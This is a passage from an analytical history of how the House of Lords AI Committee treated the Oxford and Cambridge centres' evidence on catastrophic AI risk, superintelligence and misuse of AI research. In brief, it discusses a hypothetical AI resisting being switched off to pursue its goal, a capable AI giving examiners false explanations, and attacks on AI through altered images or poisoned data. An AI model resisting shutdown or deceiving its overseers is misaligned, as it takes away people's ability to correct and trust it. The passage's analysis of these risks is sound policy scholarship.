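As summarised, the argument assumes that later systems will be able to do much more than those of 2017, and that some of their abilities could cause harm on a very large scale, whether by accident or by design. Neither assumption requires general AI. Narrow systems that attack computer networks might be enough, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin and Kunz discussed such attacks when they met the Committee in November. Wooldridge's testimony therefore did not refute the argument, since he had denied progress towards general AI but said that progress on narrow tasks was real and exciting.

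Beard and colleagues offered this part as an answer to the question about ethics, which was legitimate because the Committee had listed safety among the possible topics there. But this put a possible disaster under the same heading as privacy and consent, which governments usually assign to different officials. A department that plans for pandemics or attacks on the power grid would not ordinarily read a chapter on ethics to find risks it should plan for.

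The third part covers how governments might intervene to reduce the risk, and the potential for intervention "to make this problem worse as well as better".

This could happen in at least two ways. A government that came to believe in very powerful AI might conclude that it had to build such systems before its rivals did, and so start or speed up a race that leaves everybody less time for precautions. Three of Beard's co-authors described the danger of such a race to the Committee in November. A government might instead regulate too early and lock in rules that suit the technology of the day, a problem Cotton-Barratt had raised with MPs.

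The warning was sensible but hard for a minister to act on. A minister told that intervention may help or harm needs a way to tell which it will do, and in their summary the authors proposed no test, law, public body or sum of money. Their clearest request was that the Committee consider who would benefit from AI and recognise that policy could either raise or lower catastrophic risk.

### General AI at DeepMind

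The Committee heard about general AI from a company before hearing about it from any academic witness. On 13 September 2017, a week after the deadline for written evidence, eight members visited DeepMind's London headquarters and met two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Joe Ledsam, a clinical research scientist. According to the Committee's published note of the visit, the company's objectives included developing "the world's first general purpose learning machine that can adapt to any task".

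This was close to what Wooldridge called a nebulous dream four weeks later. Viscount Ridley and Lord Giddens, who had both visited DeepMind, were the two members who pressed Wooldridge about general AI on 10 October. The visit may have prompted their questions, though neither said so.

DeepMind's staff showed the members a program learning the arcade game *Breakout*, in which the player uses a bat and ball to knock down a wall. Over hundreds of games the program learned to win more quickly than a human player. Members also heard that AI was in its infancy and that no one could fully comprehend the capabilities of the systems people might create. The centres could have opened their own case with that last remark. At DeepMind, however, opaque systems were discussed as an important engineering challenge, and the note contains nothing about catastrophe or loss of control.

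DeepMind worried instead that premature regulation would hinder development and further research. The meeting discussed a "kite mark", the British term for a symbol showing that a product meets an agreed standard, as a possible first step towards an industry-led framework. DeepMind also described its part in creating the Partnership on AI, an industry forum for best practice, its plan to set up an internal ethics unit within a year, and the independent panel that reviewed its health care work. All of these were voluntary. Beard and colleagues also thought that government intervention could do harm, but they feared that it would increase the risk.

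So members had heard from a leading company that it was trying to build general AI, and could read in the Oxford and Cambridge submissions why advanced systems might be dangerous. Together these points make up much of the centres' argument. But they came from different people, weeks apart, and nobody connects them in either the note of the visit or the transcript of the first hearing.

### The visit to Cambridge

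CFI had also sent the Committee its own evidence. According to Beard, Stephen Cave wrote most of it, with help from staff and collaborators of both Cambridge centres. It is almost certainly AIC0182, the only one of the five submissions listed under CFI's name that has a number from the main run of evidence. The Committee then visited the centre.

On 16 November six members, including Lord Clement-Jones and Viscount Ridley, travelled to Cambridge with Mateja Jamnik, a specialist adviser to the Committee. CFI was the last of four stops. At Microsoft Research the laboratory's director, Christopher Bishop, told them that AI was overhyped but that software development was going through a transformation. His deputy, Abigail Sellen, complained that computer science courses led students to concentrate on the intelligence of systems at the expense of their intelligibility. The founders of Prowler.io,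 a start-up that wrote decision-making software for transport and finance, wanted AI to be "observable, interpretable, and controllable", partly because they needed to be able to insure their products against liability. The third stop was Healx, which looked for new uses for approved drugs. It found that the hype led people to think AI worked like magic.

By the time they reached CFI, members had spent much of the day hearing that existing AI was useful, oversold and hard to understand. Cave introduced the session, and Huw Price said the centre had ten sub-projects and outposts at Imperial College London and Berkeley. He said it had to cover both short-term and long-term issues in a way that made sense to technologists and policymakers. Four groups of researchers then gave presentations.

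#### Trust and transparency

Zoubin Ghahramani, Adrian Weller and Tameem Adel began with the problem of understanding what an AI system is doing. They said that three groups needed tools for this: developers, to find faults; users, such as defendants and their lawyers, who should be able to understand and challenge evidence produced by a machine; and investigators and auditors, when something had gone wrong. What counts as a good explanation depends on the audience, they said, so the work often overlapped with cognitive psychology.

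The CFI researchers also distinguished trust from trustworthiness. A campaign to make the public trust AI could succeed even if the systems were bad, so they wanted systems that deserved trust and a public that remained sceptical where scepticism was warranted. They thought an AI system should recognise when it had reached the limits of its understanding, alert its user and look for new information. Cotton-Barratt had asked MPs for similar research with much more capable machines in mind. The CFI researchers justified it by pointing to the courts and to ordinary faults in AI systems, so committee members could accept the case without taking a view on what machines would be like in 2050.

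#### Stories about AI

Sarah Dillon, Kanta Dihal and Beth Singler studied the stories people tell about AI and how those stories influence policy. Dillon said that the real issues concerned systems that were incompetent, or whose values were "not sufficiently aligned to society", and had little to do with malevolent machines. She added that a society's values are often unclear and so hard to reflect in a machine, and that without scrutiny AI might perpetuate the dominant narratives of the past.

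This is a modest version of the problem at the centre of FHI's work. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom was also concerned with machines that pursue the wrong aims without malice. An incompetent or badly aligned recruitment program treats some applicants unfairly, but somebody can switch it off, whereas Bostrom was thinking of a system so capable that nobody could. Dillon's formulation applies to both, but the note gives no sign that she extended it to Bostrom's kind of system.

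Dihal discussed the Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 story by the novelist Isaac Asimov. Under them, a robot may not harm a human being, must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Dihal said that this picture of domination and subjection had shaped thinking ever since, and had even formed the basis of regulations used by the US Navy. She found this perverse, because Asimov usually wrote about the laws' flaws and unintended consequences. His stories are a good introduction to the difficulty of specifying what people want from a machine, because they show robots applying seemingly complete rules to cases their makers had not imagined.

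Singler described three short films about AI, one of them called *Pain in the Machine*. Her team had released a survey with each film to collect data on public opinion.

#### Bad actors

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin and Kunz spoke about people who might use AI to do harm. The committee's note mistakenly placed all three at CSER, although Kunz worked at the closely connected CFI. Their project had begun with the question of what makes AI different for computer security and how it breaks existing ways of thinking about defence.

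Their main example was the targeted attack. A criminal can send the same crude message to a million people at almost no cost, or study one victim and write something that person is likely to believe. The second method works better but takes time, so criminals have had to save it for valuable targets. The researchers warned that AI could let hackers personalise attacks on a much greater scale. Most people would then no longer be protected by not being worth the trouble. FHI had made a similar point about fraudulent email in AIC0103.

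They also said that researchers should consider every way others might use their work, not only the ways they hoped for. Finally, they discussed the danger of an AI arms race, or a new Cold War, between nations. They wanted governments and others to move international AI development from competition to collaboration, but were not optimistic about international restrictions. They were gloomier about this than Wooldridge, who had recommended international co-operation on autonomous weapons a month before. The note does not give their reasons, but software is easier to copy and hide than a missile, which lends their pessimism some support.

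This presentation was the closest of the four to catastrophic risk. It was also the easiest for a sceptic to accept, because hackers and rival states already existed and the speakers only had to claim that AI would make them more dangerous.

#### Kinds of intelligence

The last group, Marta Halina, Henry Shevlin and José Hernández-Orallo, studied intelligence in the natural world to map possible or desirable directions for AI. They told the members that understanding of intelligence was extremely limited, and that there were no good ways of measuring its various forms and no benchmarks for assessing the progress of projects such as AlphaGo.

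The Cambridge researchers were suggesting that nobody had a good way to measure progress towards general AI. If so, there was little basis for saying that it was close. There was equally little basis for saying that it was far away or, as Wooldridge had written in his evidence, that there had been no progress at all. Nobody seems to have pointed this out at the meeting. Wooldridge's remark that general AI was "not in sight" may still have been true of what could be seen in 2017.

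The note on CFI's session does not mention general AI by name, superintelligence or human extinction, but it is a summary, and members or academics may have touched on these subjects. The session still resembles Bostrom's hearing, in that three people who had signed a submission about catastrophic risk met the Committee in person and, as far as the note shows, talked about hackers, the uses of research and an arms race. This is easily explained in their case, because they were presenting one particular project on misuse, whereas Bostrom had been free to answer more broadly.

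### The later papers

Four more submissions followed, numbered AIC0236 to AIC0239. The witness list has all four under CFI, and AIC0237 and AIC0239 under CSER as well. It gives no dates or titles, but Parliament's archive numbers for the four papers fall between those for the transcripts of the sixteenth and seventeenth of the Committee's 22 hearings. This suggests that they date from late November or early December, soon after the visit and nearly three months after the original deadline.

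The most likely purpose was to follow up the meeting. The Committee had heard four presentations at CFI and may have asked for some of the material in writing so that it could cite it. The papers can't safely be matched one to one with the presentations, because CSER's researchers contributed to two papers but gave only one presentation. The next submission in the series, AIC0240, came from NCC Group, a computer security company, which is consistent with the Committee's interest by then in malicious uses of AI.

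The visit to CFI also mattered because the Committee had not called either Cambridge centre to a public hearing. The visiting members could question CFI's researchers informally, and the centres could then put further evidence on the record. FHI gave evidence through its director's public testimony and one written submission.

### What each centre wanted from government

FHI asked for a commitment to developing AI for the common good, which was the easiest request to grant, and Bostrom had added some practical advice at the hearing. AIC0150 asked the government to change how it weighed its decisions, by considering who would gain and whether its own policies might increase catastrophic risk. In November, three of the researchers who submitted it also asked for a more collaborative foreign policy. CFI's researchers described what was missing, above all tools for explaining AI systems and measures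 of intelligence, but according to the note they did not say whether the government should pay for them. None of these requests is as definite as the Warnock-style commission that the centres had proposed to the Commons in 2016.

The Oxford and Cambridge researchers also differed in how they spoke about other countries. Bostrom had recommended safety and ethics as a comparative advantage for Britain, whereas CSER's researchers warned the Committee about nations competing over AI. The two positions are compatible, because a country could try to lead in responsible conduct without joining a race for the most powerful systems. But a minister who wanted Britain to be ahead in AI could have quoted Bostrom in support, and would have found the Cambridge researchers' advice much less useful.

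## How the report treated general AI and superintelligence

The Committee limited its 2018 report to narrow systems (page 15) and did not try to refute the centres' argument about advanced AI. On page 23, it recorded that some witnesses considered superintelligence a distraction. In the summary, it described the real risks as "far more mundane". Its chapter on risk dealt with legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons.

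### From a definition to a judgement

In its definitions, in paragraphs 14 to 16, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence accepted that a general AI might surpass human abilities, but said it would be "intellectually indistinguishable from a human being". These statements are hard to reconcile, because a machine that surpassed people, the kind FHI worried about, would be easy to tell apart from them.

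In paragraph 16 the Committee gave two reasons for using "AI" to mean narrow systems. These systems had progressed quickly and were "likely to have the greatest impact on our lives", whereas there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI. The Committee gave no date or source for the claim about impact, and supported the claim about progress with a single footnote to Michael Wooldridge's written evidence (AIC0174). Wooldridge also told the hearing of 10 October that general AI was not in sight.

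A single footnote is thin support, by the Committee's own standards, for a summary of the state of a research field. The Committee cited five submissions for the view that a few technology companies had gathered great wealth and power, which hardly anyone disputed. Eight of its members had also visited DeepMind, which was trying to build a general-purpose learning machine. The visit does not contradict Wooldridge, because having that goal does not mean DeepMind had made progress towards it. But paragraph 16 does not mention that a leading London laboratory thought the goal worth pursuing.

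Superintelligence next appears in paragraph 43, in a chapter on public understanding. The chapter opens by contrasting the humanoid robots of popular culture, "with or without murderous intentions", with a more mundane reality. The Committee then reported that many AI researchers, and witnesses connected with AI development, blamed Hollywood and inaccurate journalism for the public's unduly negative view of AI. These witnesses said such portrayals frightened people and drew attention to remote threats, such as superintelligent machines, at the expense of more immediate ones. The Committee cited submissions from the computer scientist Toby Walsh and the technology writer John Naughton for the point about remote threats, and quoted no opposing view.

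Because of the chapter it was placed in, superintelligence appeared alongside film robots as an example of what the public gets wrong. FHI and the Cambridge researchers had instead presented advanced AI as a problem for governments and scientists, and their arguments did not draw on films. Sarah Dillon of CFI had told the visiting members that malevolent machines were not the real issue.

In its summary, the Committee adopted the witnesses' opinion as its own. It wrote that many current hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". It said it had discussed a world without work and the prospect of superintelligent machines, but believed that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". This was a criticism of enthusiasts as much as of alarmists, and it did not imply that AI was safe. However, "discussed" overstated the report's treatment of superintelligence,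 which got only one sentence before the chapter on risk. Jobs and retraining got 18 paragraphs, in which the Committee compared rival forecasts and reported criticism of their methods.

The report's eighth chapter opens with three "serious issues". On liability, the law firm Kemp Little argued that AI unsettles the ideas courts rely on about how a person could reasonably be expected to behave and what harm that person could have foreseen. Chris Reed, a professor of electronic commerce law, was confident that "the law will find a solution", though he expected the litigation to be slow and very expensive. Karen Yeung, then a law professor at King's College London, objected that by the time a court found a solution "somebody will have been harmed already". The Committee could not tell whether existing law was adequate and asked the Law Commission to look into it. The Committee thought harm especially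 likely where an algorithm "learns and evolves of its own accord", a concern similar to the centres' worry about control.

Yeung's objection is stronger for a catastrophe. Compensation can work after a wrong diagnosis or a car crash, but no company could pay for the damage from a disaster on the scale that Simon Beard and his colleagues had in mind, and in the extreme case nobody would survive to claim it.

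The Committee called military use "perhaps the most emotive and high-stakes area of AI development". It admitted that only a full inquiry could examine the subject thoroughly, but said some aspects needed acknowledging "even in brief", and focused on weapons that choose or attack targets with some degree of autonomy. So members were prepared to write about lethal dangers they had not studied in depth. They could have treated general AI the same way, with a page that set out the disagreement and left it unresolved.

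### The sceptics' evidence

Wooldridge doubted that the past decade's successes on particular tasks had brought general AI any closer. He did have other concerns about AI, and the Committee also cited his submission on the concentration of wealth and power in large technology companies and on the need for people to understand how AI systems make decisions about loans and insurance.

Walsh and Naughton were making a point about attention. It holds even if general AI is possible, provided that superintelligence is remote, people can worry about only a limited number of things, and more urgent problems exist. The Committee also cited Walsh on how data tends to favour the companies that already have the most of it, and on the need to retrain workers, which suggests that he saw these as some of the more urgent problems.

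In *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords* (AIC0043), Wallace wrote that the Center for Data Innovation, a data and technology policy think tank, saw "little to no evidence" for a series of "hyperbolic fears", ranging from cataclysmic job losses, loss of privacy, and bias to human extinction and enslavement. The Center also warned policymakers not to restrict the supply of data, for example through overzealous data protection rules.

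The Committee rejected much of this. It was concerned that unrepresentative data would lead to unfair decisions, and it expected significant disruption to employment. The Center had also denied that data monopolies existed, but the Committee urged ministers and the competition regulator to review them. Of the fears that Wallace listed, the Committee came closest to the Center's view on extinction, but it did not explain why the Center should be right about that and wrong about bias.

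One possible explanation is that bias had already done damage. Witnesses told the Committee about COMPAS, a program used in American courts, which investigators had found to overestimate the risk that black defendants would reoffend. Nobody could point to a comparable case of a machine escaping human control. A committee may reasonably prefer to address documented harms over hypothetical ones. But if it applied that preference strictly, it could never recommend preparing for anything new, and the centres were mainly concerned about a mistake that people might have no chance to correct.

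Other sceptical evidence concerned the limits of deep learning. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics thought that researchers might run into "severe limitations" once they had solved the easier problems. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the method, had warned that the deep learning revolution might be ending. The Committee also noted that computers were poor at transfer learning, or using knowledge from one kind of problem to solve another. DeepMind had succeeded in applying its Go program to chess, but the Committee said such transfer was still difficult in most cases.

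### What the Committee cited the centres for

The Committee mentioned the three centres or their staff in ten places between the imaginary day at the start of the report and paragraph 334, where the discussion of autonomous weapons begins.

| Place in the 2018 report | Centre | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote 9 | FHI and CSER, with other organisations | AI could automate fraudulent emails tailored to their victims |
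| Paragraph 6 | CFI | The Committee's visit to Cambridge |
| Paragraph 112 | CFI | Correcting bias means examining algorithms as well as data |
| Paragraph 115 | CFI | More academic disciplines should work on bias |
| Paragraph 163 | FHI | High pay in industry makes AI experts hard to recruit |
| Paragraph 184 | FHI (Bostrom) | No current AI system has common sense |
| Paragraph 190 | CFI | The centre is an excellent example of collaboration between disciplines |
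| Paragraph 260 | CFI | Algorithms could tailor messages to individuals and manipulate them |
| Paragraph 321 | FHI | AI could make targeted email fraud much cheaper |
| Paragraph 326 | CFI | Other people may misuse AI research |

None of the ten is about general AI, human extinction or the loss of control over machines. Six come from CFI, and the selection represents it fairly well because it worked on near-term problems as much as on distant ones, but FHI is represented much less well. The Committee used FHI's submission for its remarks on fraud and for a passage on salaries, in which FHI suggested that a university department might receive special authority to pay more than the usual rate. The Committee did not repeat the concerns about long-term safety in that submission.

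In this part of the report, the Committee cited Bostrom, a well-known writer on superintelligence, along with IBM and the Reverend Dr Lyndon Drake, to show that no AI system could reproduce human common sense. Bostrom had said this at the hearing.

CSER appears only in a footnote, as one of several publishers of a report on malicious uses of AI. In these paragraphs the Committee cited neither AIC0150, the submission on catastrophic risk that Beard led, nor any of the four later papers from Cambridge. The argument in AIC0150 did not depend on general AI, so paragraph 16 did not answer it. The Committee considered misuse, which is one part of the subject, but did not ask how large the harm from misuse might become.

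### From slow progress to low priority

The summary's conclusion depends on two inferences from paragraph 16, although the Committee did not set them out this way. The first is that general AI must be a long way off because there has been almost no progress towards it, and the second is that the government can therefore leave it for later.

The history in the report's first chapter gave peers who knew it good reason to distrust anyone who announced that thinking machines were near. In the 1960s some experts claimed that researchers would solve machine intelligence "within a generation". In 1973 Sir James Lighthill, reviewing the field for the Science Research Council, doubted that anyone would achieve general-purpose AI in the twentieth century, if at all. He was right about the century. Enthusiasm returned in the 1980s, then collapsed again. The Committee concluded that "a note of caution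 would therefore be wise".

But the same history suggests that the rate of recent progress is a poor guide to the future. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had dismissed neural networks as a "sterile" area of research, and many of his colleagues agreed for decades. Hinton and a few others kept working on them, and by 2018 neural networks were behind most of the achievements that had prompted the inquiry. The Committee rightly drew on this history when it urged the government to fund neglected branches of AI, because the next big advance might come from one of them. If nobody can tell where the next advance will come from, a lack of visible progress is also weak evidence about how long it will take.

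In two footnotes the Committee cited Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project, one of FHI's funders, who had studied old AI forecasts. He argued that later writers had exaggerated the hype of the 1960s and that many computer scientists of the time had made far more moderate predictions. The Committee found this convincing. The failed early predictions are therefore a poor reason to dismiss AI researchers' forecasts in general.

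The surveys that Cotton-Barratt had quoted to MPs estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by some point between 2040 and 2050. The Entrepreneurs Network cited a newer survey, available by 2017, which estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2062. Neither date is very reliable, and they differ by more than a decade perhaps partly because outperforming people at every task is a harder test than matching them at almost all tasks.

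Even so, the surveys weaken the inference from Wooldridge's description of existing systems to the conclusion that general AI could wait. The researchers who answered knew how narrow those systems were, yet on average they thought general AI about as likely as not within the lifetimes of many people then alive. Bostrom also appears to have accepted the description and rejected the conclusion, since he stressed the limits of current systems to the Lords and the prospect of superior general AI to the all-party group.

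How soon to prepare for something depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the thing will arrive. Suppose that advanced AI had an even chance of arriving by 2062, and that making it safe needed 25 years of research, a figure invented for this example because nobody knew how long the research would take. Scientists who began in 2018 would finish in 2043, probably in time. If they waited until 2040, when advanced AI might be visibly close, they would finish in 2065 and would more likely than not be too late. The centres argued that not knowing how long the research would take was itself a reason to start early, particularly if a mistake could be permanent.

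The best objection to early research is that it may be wasted. Scientists in 2018 did not know how a general AI would work and might have spent years on methods that did not fit it. Cotton-Barratt had conceded to MPs that early work on most technologies carried this risk, but he made an exception for AI because of the stakes. The centres' requests were mostly modest, and his argument is stronger for a modest research programme, where little could be wasted, than for regulation, which could do harm if it rested on a wrong guess.

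The Committee accepted the case for early preparation for changes in employment. It described forecasts of jobs lost and created as "inevitably speculative", and then called for continuing analysis of how AI was developing and for policies to respond to it. It also wrote that it would be "remiss" not to expect considerable change in patterns of employment over the next 100 years. By that standard, a possibility some 45 years away was not remote. CFI's researchers had pointed out to members in Cambridge that nobody had good measures of progress towards general AI. Members could have asked a public body to monitor that progress without taking a view on superintelligence, but the summary contains no such recommendation.

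The premise about progress no longer holds. By 2026 a single AI model could hold a conversation, write software and prove new mathematical theorems, a combination far beyond any 2017 system. Westminster Brief recorded that members of the House of Lords were discussing superintelligent AI in January 2026.

### The criticism of April 2018

Complaints about the omission came within two days of publication. The Entrepreneurs Network appealed for an open mind on 17 April. On 18 April, legal bloggers from barristers' chambers published a longer criticism on the UK Human Rights Blog, *Can we build AI that doesn’t turn on us?* (2018). It described the limited form of AI in the report as possibly "a straw target".

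The blog post illustrated the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving a machine the right aims, with an example from Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. A sufficiently intelligent machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop its owner from switching it off, even without malice or a survival instinct, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. The post also gave DeepMind's chess result more weight than the Committee had. It took the result, in which a program learned in a day to beat chess software that people had worked on for years, as a sign of where the technology was heading.

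One of the Committee's firmest conclusions, in paragraph 105, was that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The UK Human Rights Blog replied that a system might deceive people if deception served its goal, even if nobody had built it to deceive. This is a serious difficulty for the rule, because an explanation protects the public only if it is true, and a machine more capable than its examiners could give them a false explanation that they found satisfactory.

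The post had weaknesses too. It relied heavily on a podcast conversation between the writer Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI. It presented some disputed claims as certain, including the claim that any sufficiently intelligent system will "of necessity" want to go on existing. It also described the Committee's proposed code as a way to reduce the risk of AI outstripping human intelligence, though that was not the code's main purpose.

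The Committee announced that it would use "AI" to mean narrow AI, and it was entitled to restrict its scope in this way. It did not invent a weak version of the centres' argument to refute, so "straw target" is not quite the right charge. Within that scope, its summary could properly report that the risks of narrow AI were mundane and pressing. But the summary also compared those risks with the prospect of superintelligent machines and declared that the risks of narrow AI were the real ones. The inquiry could not establish that, because it had excluded general AI from the start.

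### Attention and public alarm

The sceptics could answer that talk of superintelligence does harm even if it is partly right. The Committee took this worry seriously because of the experience with genetically modified crops in the 1990s and 2000s. Companies had struggled to explain how the crops would benefit ordinary consumers, people came to believe that large corporations would gain most, and opposition grew. Many of the benefits of AI would likewise arise where the public would not notice them. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* told members that an article with robots or AI in the headline was guaranteed twice as many clicks, so editors had a reason to print frightening stories.

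The Committee had little evidence that the British public was alarmed. The Royal Society had found people "broadly pragmatic" about machine learning. In a poll of 1,234 adults by the think tank Demos, 35% saw a risk to their current jobs from AI and automation, and 53% saw none. The Committee remarked that the public seemed less worried about this than many experts were. An international survey found more concern, with 57% of respondents worried that AI might threaten their jobs. These findings are about work or everyday uses of AI, and people may feel differently about superintelligence.

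Some witnesses placed responsibility on researchers. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič wrote that scientists inflated the potential of AI to win prestigious grants. David Spiegelhalter, the president of the Royal Statistical Society, complained of "utter puff" in the media but held researchers responsible for getting better stories published. Many of those who wanted a more positive account of AI were developing the technology themselves and so had an interest in public goodwill. The Committee recognised this danger and advised the government not to promote an entirely positive view.

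The argument about limited attention is harder to dismiss. Ministers' time was scarcer than space in the report, which covered even the rules on research tax credits and the definition of superfast broadband. An official responsible for both biased recruitment software and risks to human survival might well have neglected the software.

In research, though, the two causes competed less than Walsh and Naughton feared. Cotton-Barratt wanted tools for understanding learning systems because he was concerned about future machines, and the Lords wanted the same tools to protect patients, borrowers and defendants. In paragraph 105, the Committee accepted that some uses of deep neural networks might have to wait until these tools existed.

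## Misuse of AI research: from the centres' evidence to a recommendation

The Committee took up the centres' warnings about misuse but did not pursue catastrophic risk. In paragraphs 319 to 333 of its 2018 report, it cited FHI on fraudulent email and CFI's researchers on the publication of dangerous work. It then recommended that applicants for AI research grants should have to explain how others might misuse their results. This is the easiest part of the centres' evidence to trace through the inquiry, although the link between the evidence and the grant condition is partly inferred.

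### Crime and AI in 2017

Some witnesses feared that AI would make ordinary cyber-attacks more powerful, or was already doing so. The Committee took its first example, the automation of spear phishing, from FHI's submission.

The Committee was less sure whether criminals were already using AI. It cited an opinion poll from a 2017 security conference, in which 62% of attendees believed that hackers were using machine learning. Two witnesses on 28 November 2017 gave a calmer account, according to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. Mark Briers, who directed the defence and security programme at the Alan Turing Institute, said he had seen no AI-driven malware on company networks in his years in the industry, though he expected it within five to ten years. Chris Hankin of Imperial College London said that the most prominent attacks of the past year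 had succeeded because people were running out-of-date software, and had nothing to do with AI. This part of the Committee's report cites the poll but not these answers. The answers do not contradict FHI, which had described potential rather than actual criminal uses of AI.

Much of the remaining evidence concerned attacks on AI systems themselves, and here the Committee relied on other witnesses. A change to a picture that no person would notice can make an image-recognition program misidentify it. The Reverend Dr Lyndon Drake warned that somebody might use such a picture to make a driverless car crash. The Committee noted that most of these tricks failed if the image was slightly rotated or enlarged, but that recent experiments had produced more robust ones. NCC Group, a computer security company, was also worried about sabotage of the data that AI systems learn from.

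Members were surprised that the Cabinet Office's interim strategy for cyber security science, published in December 2017, mentioned the opportunities of AI but none of the risks. They asked for the final version to cover both, and for research into protecting datasets. Neither request shows any sign of the centres' influence.

### The 1% proposal

During the visit to Cambridge on 16 November, researchers at CFI told members that their colleagues in AI were often naive about what others might do with their work. They suggested that "around 1%" of AI research should not be published because its risks outweighed its benefits. The Committee did not name the speakers. They were probably Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin and Martina Kunz, whose presentation was about misuse.

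The Committee's sentence may mean 1% of all AI research, the part with a high risk of misuse, or 1% of the research on high-risk applications, which would be far less. The first reading is more natural. In paragraph 326 the Committee gave no calculation for the figure, and it may have served mainly to reassure, since it implied that researchers could still publish about 99% of their work. Even so, the Committee noted that the proposal went against the general preference for openness in AI, where even large companies often published their research freely.

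Even if only a small percentage of papers are dangerous, finding them can require a large review system. Suppose researchers write 10,000 papers in a year and 100 are too dangerous to publish. Reviewers have to look at all 10,000 to find the 100. If they catch every dangerous paper but also wrongly stop 2% of the harmless ones, they will withhold another 198, and about two thirds of the papers they withhold will be harmless. These figures are invented, but the same difficulty arises in any search for something rare. Reviewing only a few sensitive subjects would reduce it, if people could agree in advance which subjects those were.

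### The question to Briers and Hankin

Twelve days after the Cambridge visit, Lord Swinfen raised the matter with two experts, Briers and Hankin, at Westminster. In its report the Committee presented his question as a way of putting CFI's suggestion to them, so the link between the two is documented. Swinfen had not been on the visit, and he mentioned neither CFI nor the figure of 1%. He asked whether researchers should sometimes not publish, and whether the government should consider a mechanism, voluntary or mandatory, like the defence advisory notice system, through which officials ask editors to withhold information that could damage national security. He also asked whether there should be a code of ethics.

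Briers began with "In short, yes, I do", which could have answered any of these questions. He thought all AI researchers had a duty to ensure that their work did not lend itself to obvious misuse, but he wanted guidelines and case-by-case judgement instead of definite rules. He gave the example of 3D printing, which people had used to make weapons but which might also bring great medical advances, and asked whether anybody should have kept it off the market. The comparison does not quite fit CFI's proposal, because the Cambridge researchers wanted to withhold a small fraction of results, which is more like refusing to publish the plans for a printed gun than like banning the printer.

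Hankin broadly agreed with Briers. He pointed to "bug bounties", which software companies pay to people who report a flaw privately, so that it can be repaired before the public hears of it. The research institute he led was also willing to send its papers to contacts at the National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that protects British networks, for checking before publication. This was much closer than bug bounties to what CFI had in mind. He thought researchers were mostly responsible about disclosure, but warned that publishing a new vulnerability without such checks would give attackers something to exploit.

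In paragraph 327 the Committee reported the bug bounties but left out the checks. Readers of the report would therefore think Hankin more sceptical of restraint than he was, and would not learn that one group of British researchers already accepted review before publication. His example has limits, though. The National Cyber Security Centre had helped to fund much of the country's cyber security research and had the expertise to judge it, but no public body was in that position for AI research as a whole.

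Neither witness answered the question about defence notices. Swinfen then asked whether some researchers should have security vetting. Briers thought they should for certain applications, but considered vetting the whole research community impractical. When the chairman asked about a common code of ethics, Hankin suggested that the Turing Institute might promote one, and Briers said this could become part of its agenda.

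### *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*

In February 2018, while the Committee was finishing its report, 26 researchers published a much fuller treatment of the subject, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). It surveyed how criminals, terrorists and oppressive governments might use AI and considered how to prevent this. Seven of the 26 gave FHI as an affiliation and four gave CSER. Three worked at OpenAI, among them Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later helped to found the AI company Anthropic. Others came from the computer security firm Endgame, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and several universities. Joanna Bryson, who disputed Bostrom's account of AI safety a few months later, was also an author.

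The work began with a workshop at Oxford in February 2017, which brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cyber security, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The resulting paper also drew on later research, and noted that not everyone at the workshop necessarily endorsed all its findings. It reasoned from what AI could already do to what an attacker might do with it, and illustrated the results with imagined scenarios, but included no experiments to measure the threat. This method is good at finding possibilities but cannot show how likely each one is.

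They considered only deliberate attempts to undermine somebody's security, and only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or was plausible within five years. They left out accidents, mass unemployment and a race between rivals to cut corners on safety, although they called such threats "real, important, and urgent". They also left out forecasts of machines that would surpass people at every task. The Committee could therefore discuss the remaining subject, people's misuse of narrow AI, without changing its definition of AI or its opinion of superintelligence.

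Brundage and colleagues expected AI to change the threats in three ways. It would make existing attacks cheaper, so more people could carry them out, more often and against more victims. It would make new attacks possible, both by doing things that people could not practically do themselves and by giving attackers weaknesses to exploit in defenders' own AI systems. It would also tend to make attacks more effective, more precisely aimed and harder to trace. They applied this analysis to digital security, physical security (chiefly drones and other machines) and political security, by which they meant surveillance, propaganda and faked recordings. In politics, they were most worried about authoritarian states, but thought that democracies might also find it harder to hold truthful public debates.

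They did not claim to know whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run, since defenders can use AI too, as they already did in spam filters. They thought the most destructive attacks were also the least likely, because governments and large companies have the most to lose and can pay for protection. Individuals, small businesses and poorer states would be more exposed, and would need defences that were cheap or built into the products they already used. These risks are quite different from the extinction risks for which the centres were known.

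The Committee cited the work in a footnote to the imaginary day that opens its 2018 report. In the story, a citizen receives an email, apparently from a partner, asking for bank login details, and wonders how the fraudsters imitated the partner's writing style so well. According to the footnote, a member of the inquiry's team consulted the work on 1 March 2018, twelve days before the Committee ordered its report to be printed. The Committee had finished hearing witnesses by then, so it could not question anyone about the findings.

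FHI's submission and this footnote are hardly independent sources for the warning about phishing. Miles Brundage and Allan Dafoe, who produced the submission, also co-wrote the February document, as did four of the six people whom the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk names in connection with Beard's submission. The Committee heard much the same point from Oxford, in Cambridge and in print, but always from one circle of colleagues. This may not weaken the argument, but the repetition adds little to the evidence for it.

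### The condition on grants

In paragraph 328 the Committee concluded that the potential for others to cause harm with well-meaning AI research was "significant", and that researchers "must be alive to" the ethical implications of their work. It thought the Turing Institute and the planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation were well placed to advise them, but believed advice would not be enough. In paragraph 329 it therefore recommended that universities and research councils fund AI researchers only if their applications showed an awareness of how others might misuse the research and set out the steps they would take to prevent this.

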